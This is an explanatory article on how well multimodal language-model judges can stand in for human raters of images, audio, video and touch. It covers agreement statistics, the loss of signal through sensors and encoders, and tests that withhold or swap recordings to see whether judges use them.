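# Which senses a language-model evaluator can judge, and why touch and bodily space are hard

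## What does it mean for a language model to judge a sight, a sound or a touch?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Many current models also take in images, audio or video. A judge model is a language model used in place of a human rater to score or compare things such as essays, generated photographs, synthetic voices or clips of a robot folding towels. It is usually one of the models that take in more than text. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), and it has been standard for grading free-form text since 2023. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites an early result supporting the practice, in which the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time on two chatbot tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

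Text is the easy case, because the model receives the same words that a human rater reads. A sight, a sound or a touch must first be recorded in a form the model can take in. The model's judgment can then replace a person's only if people form a stable impression and the recording captures what that impression depends on. Cameras and microphones make such recordings easily, but no device as familiar records the feel of a fabric or the effort of lifting a box.

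### Scores, comparisons and checklists

A judge model is given a written instruction, called a prompt, and the item to judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge must rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and write out its reasoning before the number. In a pairwise prompt, the judge sees two responses and chooses the better one. A prompt can also contain a checklist of criteria, usually called a rubric, and the judge decides how far the item meets each one.

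Judging items in pairs can give different results from scoring each one alone, for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a comparison in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. An automatic grader built on GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it judged answers in pairs. But pairwise judgments give only relative order. A judge can correctly pick the softer of two paving stones when both are hard. Single scores therefore remain important, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, where the absolute level matters, such as in marking schoolwork.

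Models that compare two answers are influenced by the order of the answers, and they favour longer answers and text they generated themselves. Scoring with a rubric avoids some of these biases, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that models still tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the list. Shuffling the options a few times reduced the resulting error for most models, but it brought their scores closer to human scores mainly where the bias had been strong.

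Developers accept these faults because human raters are expensive and slow. Developers use language-model evaluators most visibly to score benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, but also to filter data. For example, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had GPT-5 rate the quality of conversations between paid participants and an AI agent, and kept only those that scored at least 80 out of 100.

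A judge's verdict can also serve as a reward, a number that training pushes a model to increase. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes a simple version, in which a judge rates each response on a fixed scale and a formula turns the rating into a reward. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a judge that looks at a picture, a question and a proposed answer together and gives a score used to compute the reward. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 models as judges of software agents that operate a computer. Each judge saw the last five states of a session, with the agent's written reasoning and actions, and returned "success" or "fail". Errors are especially harmful when verdicts serve as rewards, because training then steers the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

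### One pillow, three tasks

Suppose a shop wants to know how soft a pillow is. It could ask a customer to squeeze the pillow, or it could ask a judge model. It could give the model a film of a hand pressing the pillow, a copywriter's description of it as "plush, slow to spring back", or just the product's name. The model might answer "soft, 8 out of 10" in all three cases, even though each answer would rest on quite different evidence.

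With the film, the model judges the stimulus itself, or at least the visible part of it. For example, in *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received generated images and videos of physical interactions, along with the rubric that human raters used. Its instructions were to rely only on what was visible and not to assume missing objects. A recording may still leave something out. *Omni-Judge* (2026) points out that earlier video judges dealt almost entirely with silent clips, from which a model cannot judge whether the soundtrack fits.

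With the copywriter's sentence, the model judges a text about the stimulus. Published results often blur the difference between this and judging the stimulus itself. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice deliberate faults in questions that mostly come with images, such as a picture that contradicts the text. A panel of three judge models graded the written replies and agreed with human graders on 78 percent of a 180-item sample. This is fairly good evidence that the panel can grade written replies, but it doesn't show that the panel can judge a picture.

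Given only the words "memory-foam pillow", the model uses general knowledge to predict what people would say. It will often be right, because most such pillows are soft, but it will be wrong about one that has gone hard with age, which is presumably the one the shop wanted to catch. The model may make the same mistake when given the film, if it recognises a pillow and answers from what it knows about pillows in general.

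The film also makes it harder to decide which human ratings to compare the model with. In *Perceptual judgments for the softness of materials under indentation*, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2022) showed people clips of a block being pressed by a mechanical indentor and asked them to rate how soft it looked on a 100-point scale. They varied the depth, the speed and the material. Deeper presses raised the ratings most, but faster playback also raised them, even when the block was the same. People can therefore form an impression of softness by eye, and that impression depends on the motion in the image as well as the material. A model that sees the film should be compared with people who saw the film. Whether their ratings match those of people who squeezed the pillow is a separate question that needs an experiment.

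### What the hand and the body take in

Sight responds to light, hearing to vibrations in the air, and smell and taste to chemicals. Touch is less unified than any of these. The review *Synthetic and Bio-Artificial Tactile Sensing* separates the cutaneous sense, which uses receptors in the skin, from the kinaesthetic sense, which uses receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. The haptic sense combines the two, as when a hand explores an object.

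*Self‐Powered Neuromorphic Touch Sensors Based on Triboelectric Devices* lists the four main types of receptor for mechanical contact in the hairless skin of the palm and fingertips. Merkel cells respond to steady pressure and edges, Ruffini endings to stretching of the skin, Meissner corpuscles to slow vibration and the beginnings of slip, and Pacinian corpuscles to fast, very faint vibration. Separate receptors detect temperature and pain. A hand sliding over the pillow therefore feels the resistance of the filling, the fine vibration from the weave and the coolness of the cover all at once.

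Proprioception is the sense of one's own body: where the limbs are, how they move, how much tension and effort is involved, and whether the body is balanced. It overlaps heavily with the kinaesthetic sense. Muscle spindles supply much of the information about posture and movement, and Golgi tendon organs detect load. Machines have rough counterparts to these signals. In artificial hands, according to *Integration of proprioception in upper limb prostheses through non-invasive strategies*, a count of motor turns can replace muscle length, and motor current can replace tendon tension.

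No receptor in the skin measures softness directly. A common hypothesis is that people infer it by combining force, depth of indentation and the spread of contact across the fingertip. In *An elasticity-curvature illusion decouples cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in active exploration* (2021), small, yielding spheres and large, stiff ones made nearly the same contact with the skin. People could not tell them apart when the spheres touched a passive finger, which left out some of these cues, but they could when they pressed the spheres themselves. In *The Impact of Task Context on Pleasantness and Softness Estimations* (2025), people gave lower softness ratings when they pressed an object than when they grasped or pinched it, so "How soft is this pillow?" is underspecified unless the question also says how the hand touches the pillow.

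### Putting a number on agreement

The plainest measure of a judge is percent agreement. If a person and a model each label 100 pillow clips "good" or "bad" and give the same label to 75, they agree 75 percent of the time. Some of those matches are luck, however. If each side says "good" half the time, then two raters who ignored the clips would still match on about 50. Chance-corrected agreement takes the luck out by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

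(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If two raters each said "good" 90 percent of the time, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so 82 percent agreement would score 0. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while Scott's pi uses the two raters' combined label frequencies.

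Correcting for chance agreement can change how a result looks. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) had a judge model apply human-written criteria to images, audio and video that other models had generated. The judge agreed with human raters on 70.8 percent of judgments, but Scott's pi, which corrects for chance, was only 0.41. Some of the disagreement is not due to errors by the judge, because the human raters saw the whole response and never saw the criteria.

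When the output is a ranking or a graded score, researchers often use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items. Suppose people rank five pillows from firmest to softest and a model produces the same list with two neighbours swapped. Spearman's rank correlation uses the sum of the squared differences in rank. The two swapped pillows are each off by one place, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90. A model that rated all five pillows as very hard would still score 1 if its ratings put them in the right order.

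Accuracy can mislead for yes-or-no verdicts when one answer is correct much more often than the other. If 90 of 100 pillows are soft, a judge that always answers "soft" is 90 percent accurate without distinguishing soft pillows from firm ones. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate (the share of soft pillows the judge calls soft) and the correct-rejection rate (the share of firm pillows it calls firm). This judge scores (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, which is chance whatever the mix of soft and firm pillows. Youden's J, the hit rate plus the correct-rejection rate minus 1, gives the same information on another scale. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so a judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.70 has a J of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

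Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge multiplies every true difference by its J. If 80 percent of one factory's pillows are soft and 60 percent of another's are, a judge with a J of 0.60 will measure a gap of 12 points instead of 20. They also describe two judges that had to detect rule violations, which made up 8.3 percent of cases. The judge that caught 57 percent of the violations had higher plain accuracy than the one that caught 76 percent, but lower balanced accuracy.

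Zhou and colleagues' data filter lets us compare the measures on real verdicts. One of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand, 40 as passes and 11 as fails. GPT-5 passed 34 of the 40 and failed 9 of the 11.

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (34 + 9) / 51 | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.843 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) | 0.59 |
| Hit rate | 34 / 40 | 0.85 |
| Correct-rejection rate | 9 / 11 | 0.82 |
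| Youden's J | 0.85 + 0.82 − 1 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.67 + 1) / 2 | 0.83 |

There were only 11 fails, so a single different verdict would move the correct-rejection rate by nine points, and the last three rows are less reliable than they look. For a filter, the most useful figure may instead be the share of passed conversations that deserved to pass, which was 34 of 36 for GPT-5.

### Why other people are the yardstick

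How soft a pillow feels has no right answer apart from what people report, and people differ, so the standard for a model is how closely people agree with each other. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa and related measures to choose judges, arguing that agreement between raters doesn't matter when the right answer is known. Their objection may hold for rule violations, but it doesn't apply to impressions such as softness.

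*From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives an example from an unrelated field, the study of language models' inner workings. Human annotators labelled 58 items and agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.29, while a model agreed with them at 0.44. The model's score is poor compared with perfect agreement but good compared with the humans' agreement with one another. When people agree so little, however, a model can match them this well without showing that anyone is measuring a shared quality.

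Statisticians have turned the comparison into formal tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each person in turn to see which of the two agrees better with the remaining raters. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. This test requires everyone to rate the same items, which seldom happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement among the ratings does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough.

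### Where models and people differ on text

Language-model judges can fail to match people even when the task requires no sensory judgement. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, chatted with an AI service agent and then filled in a survey about it. Thirty-one language models played the same role. On an overall index of closeness to human users, which covers behaviour, task outcomes and survey ratings, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

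The survey ratings are the most direct evidence about judging. On closeness to human ratings, people scored 97.4 percent and the models scored between 61.6 and 78.3 percent. Even the best model was off by more than a fifth of the scale on average. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 percent of the scale and its overall performance by 18 percent, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Because the bias changes direction between questions, subtracting a constant amount would not correct it, and it has to be measured against people's ratings on each question.

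Stronger models than these 31 now exist, but within the group, capability was a poor predictor of how closely a model's ratings matched the participants'. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and old model, came closest, ahead of GPT-5.1. Some of the gap may instead arise because the participants took part in the conversations, repeating order numbers and correcting the agent's mistakes, while the models only read the transcripts, where tedium is easier to miss.

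## What must hold before a model's verdict can stand in for a person's?

A model's verdict can replace a person's only if people share an impression and the model's input contains the information that impression depends on. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) state both conditions in *GrowLoop*, which describes a system they built at Amap, a mapping company in the Alibaba Group. In that system, language models write and revise a rubric for judging how human-like a chatbot's replies are. In an appendix on future work, they argue that the method will transfer to any modality where people perceive the quality holistically and where current models "can natively capture the underlying signal". They expect visual realism and judgments across two senses, such as whether music suits a film, to qualify as models improve. They put touch, proprioception and the perception of spatial dynamics out of scope.

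All their experiments used text, so they propose the conditions without testing them on other senses. They leave touch out because, they write, it demands "grounded physical understanding", which current language-model agents lack. That reason doesn't quite match either condition. A model could understand a great deal about pillows but receive no signal from the one it is judging, or it could receive a perfect pressure recording and fail to interpret it. A better sensor would supply the missing signal but wouldn't help the model interpret it, so the two faults need separate tests.

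### Do people share an impression?

According to *LLaVA-Assessor* (2026), people rating a picture first form an overall impression of its quality, then turn that impression into a number. The average of these numbers across many raters is the mean opinion score, a common measure of quality for pictures, video and speech. For the score to be reliable, a person who rates the same thing twice should give roughly the same answer, and different people should roughly agree.

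A person can judge consistently and still disagree with other people. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people watched pairs of generated videos and chose the better one. On average, two people chose the same video 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.273. However, one rater judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7 percent of the time. This suggests that impressions were steady within a person but differed between people, though the evidence for steadiness comes from a single rater, who was also a co-author.

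The panel reached no agreed verdict on many individual pairs of videos, but pooling its 2,696 votes still sorted six video generators into three clearly separated groups. A judge model could therefore stand in for the panel's ranking of the generators.

Lin and colleagues found similar disagreement over text. Three experts rated 712 chatbot replies as fatal, poor or good, and all three agreed on 364 (51.1 percent), far more than the roughly 11 percent (3 × 1/27) expected if they had rated at random. The researchers required the judge model to match the experts where they agreed, but only to give a reasonable opinion where they differed.

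Accepting any score within the experts' range is fairer than requiring one right answer when they disagree, but it makes errors hard to detect in nearly half the cases. For one reply, the experts gave all three possible scores, so any score from the model would have counted as correct. In its best result, the system picked the reply that experts preferred in 87 percent of pairs, but that figure covers only replies on which the experts were unanimous.

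An average can also hide disagreement. If half of all customers rate a firm pillow 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it 8, the mean is 5, a rating no customer gave. *SpeechQualityLLM* (2025) describes one way to avoid this, in which the model adapts its rating of a speech recording to a type of listener specified in the prompt, such as someone highly sensitive to background noise. Researchers would then have to check the ratings against real listeners of that type, which is a harder test than matching an average.

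Touch brings a further difficulty because people feel things by moving their hands, as *The Potential of Haptic Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Two customers who squeeze the same pillow differently receive different signals. A researcher can ask everyone to press once with a flat palm, or record each hand's movement along with the rating. Otherwise, there is no single stimulus to record for the model.

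When a model fails on touch, it can be unclear whether the fault lies in people's labels or in the sensor recordings. *RCT* (2026) presents a dataset in which a robot pressed touch sensors against 122 industrial materials. Predictions of whether an unseen material was hard or soft scored about as well as always giving the more common answer. *RCT* offers two explanations. People's hardness labels varied, and the study's summary of force and depth may have missed the shape of the force curve, which could carry the best evidence of hardness. More sensor data would help only with the second problem.

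### Where the signal goes missing

Native signal capture means that the model takes in a recording of the stimulus itself, in enough detail to carry the quality in question. Suppose again that a shop films a hand pressing a pillow and asks a judge model how soft the pillow is. The signal passes through six stages:

1. Stimulus: the hand pushes, the filling yields and the cover creases.
2. Sensor: a camera collects light from one side. It does not respond to force, warmth or faint vibration.
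3. Sampled recording: the camera stores perhaps 30 frames a second, and the software that feeds the model keeps only some of them, often at reduced size.
4. Encoder: a neural network turns each frame into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which preserve some features of the image better than others.
5. Model: the language model combines the embeddings with the words of the prompt.
6. Verdict: the model writes "8 out of 10".

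Information lost at the sensor is easy to overlook because the recording can still look complete. Some touch sensors photograph the imprint an object leaves in a soft gel. *Wake up for Touch! Mask-isolated Tactile Alignment Learning in MLLMs* (2026) describes a fabric that hardly deformed on contact, so its imprint resembled that of a smooth, rigid surface, and one model described the fabric as "metallic".

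Information theory has a general rule for such chains, the data-processing inequality. Call the property X, the recording R, the embeddings E and the verdict V. If each stage works only from the output of the one before it, they form the chain

X → R → E → V

and the inequality is

I(X; V) ≤ I(X; E) ≤ I(X; R).

Here I(X; R) is the mutual information between the property and the recording, which measures in bits how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the property. No later stage can restore information about the pillow that an earlier stage lost. A better encoder or a larger model can reduce losses after the recording but cannot make up for a loss before it.

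General knowledge about pillows doesn't solve this problem, because it is the same whether the pillow in the film is soft or hard. But a product name in the prompt can carry information about that particular pillow, in which case it has to count as part of the recording.

The inequality only requires a recording to keep the information that people's ratings depend on. A photograph loses the smell of a room, but that doesn't matter if the question is whether the furniture matches. A person who is unsure about a pillow can press it again to learn more, while a model judging from a fixed film cannot.

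### The sealed carton

Consider an opaque carton that is equally likely to be full or empty and looks the same either way. A judge model watches a film of it standing on a table and must say which it is. Because the footage is identical in both cases, the judge answers "full" with the same probability, q, in both. It is right with probability q when the carton is full and 1 − q when it is empty, so its expected accuracy is

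0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5.

Neither the value of q nor the quality of the model's reasoning makes a difference. A judge may beat 50 percent by luck in a short test, but not in the long run.

Now suppose that the shop's staff usually tape full cartons shut and leave empty ones untaped, so that the tape, a proxy cue, points to the right answer 70 percent of the time for full and empty cartons alike. If the film shows nothing else of use, no judge can do better than follow the tape and be right 70 percent of the time. Determining whether the carton is full takes 1 bit of information, and the tape supplies only about 0.12 bits.

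A high score is evidence that a model perceives a property only if the test breaks the link between that property and the cues that usually accompany it. On this shop's cartons, the judge would score well above chance by relying on the tape, without seeing how heavy the cartons are. In a shop where staff tape cartons at random, its accuracy would drop to 50 percent. In a shop that mostly tapes empty cartons for return, so that the tape gives the right answer only 30 percent of the time, the judge would score below chance.

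### Gaps between the samples

Information can also be lost between sampled frames. Taking 32 evenly spaced frames from a 16-second clip leaves 0.5 seconds between frames. A 0.1-second glitch at a random moment has a probability of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 of appearing in a frame. If the clip contains three such glitches at independent moments, all three will fall between frames about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

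The software would need a frame every 0.1 seconds, or 160 frames for the clip, to be sure of catching the glitch. Widely spaced frames are enough to catch lasting changes, such as a cup that vanishes from a table and never returns. But even a well-timed frame may not reveal a fault in movement, because a single still of a jerky walk can look normal.

The Nyquist limit applies to signals that repeat, such as vibrations. A device that takes f samples a second can faithfully record only frequencies below f / 2, so two frames a second can capture only movements that repeat less than once a second. Faster movements may show up as false slow ones, which is why wheels on film sometimes seem to turn backwards.

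The limit also applies to touch. The glove in *TouchBench* (2026) took 98 samples a second, enough only for vibrations below 49 hertz, and models using its data did no better than chance on phone vibration. The Pacinian corpuscles in human skin are most sensitive at around 250 hertz, so a sensor would need more than 500 samples a second to capture even that frequency.

### How models take in pictures, sound and video

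Most multimodal models are single-modality models with adaptors added for other inputs, according to the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (2026). In the usual design, as Zhou and Yang (2025) describe it in *HoloLLM*, an encoder turns the input into embeddings, and a projector converts these into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. The language model then processes these tokens along with the prompt.

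The encoder typically divides an image into small square patches and produces an embedding for each. How much detail survives depends partly on the image's size when it is divided. Inbasekar and colleagues criticise older video metrics for shrinking every frame to 224 × 224 pixels. This reduces a full high-definition frame from about 2.07 million pixels to 50,176, or 2.4 percent as many, and a flaw eight pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel. Some projectors then compress the embeddings further into a fixed number of tokens, however detailed the image is.

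The system in *SpeechQualityLLM* connects an audio encoder to the language model Llama 3.1-8B and answers questions about the quality of speech. One of the two encoders its developers tried, OpenAI's Whisper, works on 16,000 samples a second, so it receives nothing above 8,000 hertz. That is enough to understand speech, but young listeners can hear up to about 20,000 hertz. A judge with this encoder could not tell whether a recording of cymbals was missing the frequencies above 8,000 hertz.

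A transcript removes far more, including tone of voice. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes sarcasm for sincerity as a result. The paper also objects more broadly that even models with image and audio input have only "derivative" access to the world, because they receive embeddings and do not explore with a body. The conversion into embeddings is not a convincing objection by itself, since the ear also converts sound into another form before the brain receives it, and what matters is which differences survive. The lack of exploration is a more serious problem for touch, where moving the hand produces the signal.

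Models usually receive video as a selection of still frames, which someone has to choose. Inbasekar and colleagues chose frames to suit the question. They gave their main judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, frames in one of three patterns, at the video's original resolution.

| Quality to judge | Frames selected | Gap in a 5-second clip | Gap in an 8-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, lighting, match to the request | 32, evenly spaced | 0.16 s | 0.25 s |
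| Whether people, objects and places stay the same | 16, evenly spaced | 0.31 s | 0.50 s |
| Smoothness, flicker, physics, human bodies | Every fifth frame of the first 60, about 12 in all | 0.17 s | 0.17 s |

The gaps in the last row assume 30 frames a second. The researchers meant this to be the dense pattern, for brief faults, and they concentrated on the first two seconds because they expected such faults to be most apparent when an action begins. But five of the six generators produced clips of about five seconds, and for those the pattern is no denser than 32 frames spread over the whole clip. It would catch a randomly timed 0.1-second glitch about 24 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the 32 frames. It would also make a flicker that repeated every five frames look steady.

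If faults do cluster at the start, the comparison is less unfavourable. The researchers ran six ablation studies, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, but none varied the choice of frames. Choosing frames to suit the quality being judged is sensible, but this way of doing it remains untested.

### Senses with no standard input

A user can give any multimodal model an image file, but touch, force, smell and taste have no equivalent. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) writes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio, and calls smell and taste understudied. Sensor gloves and gel-based fingertips can already record touch, and gas sensors can detect the airborne compounds that make up a smell. The forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato’s cave* also lists temperature, proprioception and pain among the human inputs that current models lack.

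Researchers can build a custom input for a new sensor. *HapticLLaMA* (2025), for example, describes a model that receives vibration signals as tokens and writes captions for them. It does not cover force feedback or temperature.

In HoloLLM, Zhou and Yang connected a language model to video, depth cameras, infrared, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), short-wavelength radar, radio tags and WiFi, whose signals change as people move through them. The web has millions of captioned examples for cameras, but radar and WiFi had only a few thousand laboratory samples. They therefore started from an image encoder already matched to text and added a specialised encoder for each sensor.

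On one dataset, the model had to choose a person's action from a list. The table gives the percentage it got right, first when the same people and rooms appeared in training and testing, then when the people or the rooms were new.

| Sensor | Same people and rooms | New people | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 99.8 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Depth camera | 99.7 | 98.9 | 91.6 |
| Radar | 95.8 | 88.0 | 61.4 |
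| LiDAR | 84.2 | 66.5 | 41.4 |
| WiFi | 52.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

The WiFi model's results look respectable, but they get worse when the people or rooms change. The model had probably learned patterns specific to the people and rooms in its training data and relied on them, much as the judge of cartons relied on the tape.

Comparing encoders also helps show where information is lost. On depth recordings from new rooms, a baseline model scored 3.3 percent with only the general image encoder and 73.4 percent with a specialised one. The recordings therefore contained the information, but the general encoder did not pass it on in a usable form. For WiFi, the same change raised the score only from 4.7 to 11.3 percent, so either the recordings lack information that holds across rooms or the training set was too small for the model to find it.

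Zhou and Yang's solution to the shortage of text would not work for softness. They took their descriptions from the video, partly with the help of another model, and used the same description for every sensor. This works for actions because a camera and a radar can record the same fall. But a camera cannot record how a pillow feels, so people would have to squeeze the pillows and report how soft they feel.

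### Using the recording, and using people's scale

A recording that contains the answer doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Liang describes "modality collapse", in which a model relies on one dominant input and ignores the others. *Wake up for Touch!* includes a possible example. All the models compared misread fine surface texture, which the researchers attribute to a failure to use the touch signal properly and to the dominance of vision.

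Models that judge answers about images have a related fault. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that they give too much credit to answers that are logically coherent but wrong about the image. In some cases the judge had misperceived the image. In others it perceived the image as people did but still preferred the answer that contradicted it. Better perception would not have helped in those cases, because the judge already had the right information. Since coherent answers are often also correct, a judge with this fault can still have high agreement with people. Researchers therefore need to withhold or alter the image and see whether the verdict changes.

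The model's scale must also match people's if anyone uses its scores as absolute levels. Inbasekar and colleagues gave the same 120 videos, questions and frame selections to Gemini 3 Flash and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they converted the scores into head-to-head wins, both judges ranked the six generators in the same order. But Claude's scores were about one point lower on the five-point scale, with generator averages from 2.95 to 3.25, compared with 3.74 to 4.28 for Gemini. A company that required an average of at least 4 would accept four of the six generators using Gemini's scores and none using Claude's.

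Adding one point to Claude's scores would correct them only roughly, because the gap between the two models' scores ranged from 0.36 points for physical mechanics to 1.34 for scene consistency. It would also assume that Gemini's scale is the right one. People in the study only chose between pairs of videos, so their votes don't show which model's scores are too low or too high. To find that out, people would have to score the videos on the same five-point scale.

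## How can one tell whether a judge is using the signal at all?

A judge model can match people's verdicts without using the recording. It may pick up cues from the prompt or from the wording of the answer it is marking, or it may simply give the most common verdict. To rule these out, researchers use signal-removal tests, in which they withhold, swap or alter the recording and check whether the verdict changes.

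### Right answers without the picture

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a picture, a question about it and two written answers, and counted how often each judge chose the answer people preferred. Then they repeated the test without the picture. On one benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent. None of the six models compared lost as much as five points on either of two benchmarks.

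The judges mostly chose the answer with more detail and explanation. One question asked for the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture didn't show it, while the other gave an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined. People preferred the more informative answer about 68 percent of the time on this benchmark, so a judge that favored detail would usually agree with them. When the researchers rebalanced the items so that the more detailed answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to around 55 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

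Base rates can have the same effect. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that kept some of their score without any images by always giving the same answer, which matched a frequent label.

Other cues are too subtle for a person to spot. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that marks such answers has the same cues available.

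### Withholding and swapping the recording

The simplest test is to run the judge twice on each item, once with the recording and once without it. A second test is to swap in another item's recording while keeping the prompt the same. Both tests work equally well for sound clips and touch recordings.

Suppose people call 50 of a shop's 100 pillows soft and 50 firm, and the product name suggests the right answer for 75 percent of each kind. One invented judge reads the film correctly 90 percent of the time and goes by the name only when there is no film. Another always goes by the name. Their accuracy would be:

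| Judge | Real film | Another pillow's film | No film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives the film | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Guesses from the name | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A judge that perceives the film does worst when given the wrong one, because it then judges a pillow picked at random. With no film, it can still use the name.

If the names were right 90 percent of the time, both judges would score 90 percent with or without the film, and only swapping the film would tell them apart. A small drop in accuracy when the recording is missing therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignores it. In Zou and colleagues' study, the fall to 55 percent on rebalanced items is stronger evidence than the one-point drop. Comparing verdicts item by item also helps, because overall accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions.

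The result also depends on how the tester withholds the recording. When Asadi and colleagues left out the images without saying so, leading models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60 percent of the time and kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual benchmark accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess. A tester who announces that the recording is missing may therefore underestimate how much of a model's score comes from the text.

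*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) ran both tests on 26 judges that scored written answers out of 10. It replaced each picture with a black image or an unrelated one and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. With a black image, the average fall was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. At those rates, an answer that first scored 9 would drop to about 1.7 with Gemini but only to about 7.5 with GPT-5.1. With an unrelated picture, the average falls were 0.96 for Gemini and 0.30 for GPT-5.1.

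Every commercial model in that study reacted more strongly to the wrong picture than to the black one. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found the reverse with four commercial judges, which changed their verdict on 77 percent of items when the picture was blank but on 57 percent when it was the wrong picture. A judge can notice that a picture is missing without checking what a picture shows, so swapping in the wrong picture is a more informative test than blanking it.

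### Changing one thing at a time

In a more precise test, the researcher changes a single feature. The verdict should change if the feature is relevant, such as how far the pillow sinks under the hand, but not if it is irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall behind the pillow. Neither result is strong evidence alone, because a judge that always gives the same verdict will pass the second test, and one that answers erratically can appear to pass the first.

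The researcher also has to show that a supposedly irrelevant change really is irrelevant. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, studied judges of edited photographs, using 1,196 edits and 13 cues meant to be harmless, such as a watermark, a brightness change or a small sticker. They checked the visual cues with people and with automatic validators, which they had first tested on deliberately damaged edits. They left one cue, an inset added to the picture, out of their totals because it may have affected the quality of the edit.

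They also measured how much each judge's ratings varied between identical runs. For following instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings moved by roughly 1.4 points out of 10, while Kimi K2.5's moved by about 0.2. A one-point shift is therefore within Gemini's usual variation but well outside Kimi's. Even allowing for this variation, harmless cues affected every judge. A sticker covering at most 4 percent of the frame moved ratings more than brightening or recolouring the whole picture did.

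Falsely telling the judges that most people preferred one of two edits also changed how well they matched real human preferences. For all five judges, agreement rose when the invented majority favoured the edit people had actually chosen and fell when it favoured the other.

When a judge compares two items, the researcher can swap their order and ask again. A judge that chose A should now choose B, because the preferred item has moved. *PlaylistEval* (2026) applied this test to judges of written answers about long videos. Qwen-3.8-Max gave the same letter both times for 14.8 percent of pairs, and the weaker Gemma-4-26B did so for 49.1 percent. A judge that chose at random would repeat its letter half the time, so the second figure could reflect guessing or a fixed preference for one position.

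Repeating the question in the original order helps distinguish reversals caused by the order from those that happen by chance. In Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen 3.5 reversed 60.9 percent of its decisions when the order changed but only 10.5 percent when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Most of the reversals after the order changed were therefore due to the order.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, correct for the effect of image order by asking in both orders and adding the judge's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours one image. Suppose a judge's real preference for image A adds 0.4 to A's log-odds, while position adds 1.0 when A comes first and subtracts 1.0 when it comes second. A's log-odds are then 1.4 and −0.6, so if asked only once, the judge would pick whichever image it saw first. Adding the two results cancels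 the effect of position and leaves 0.8 in A's favour.

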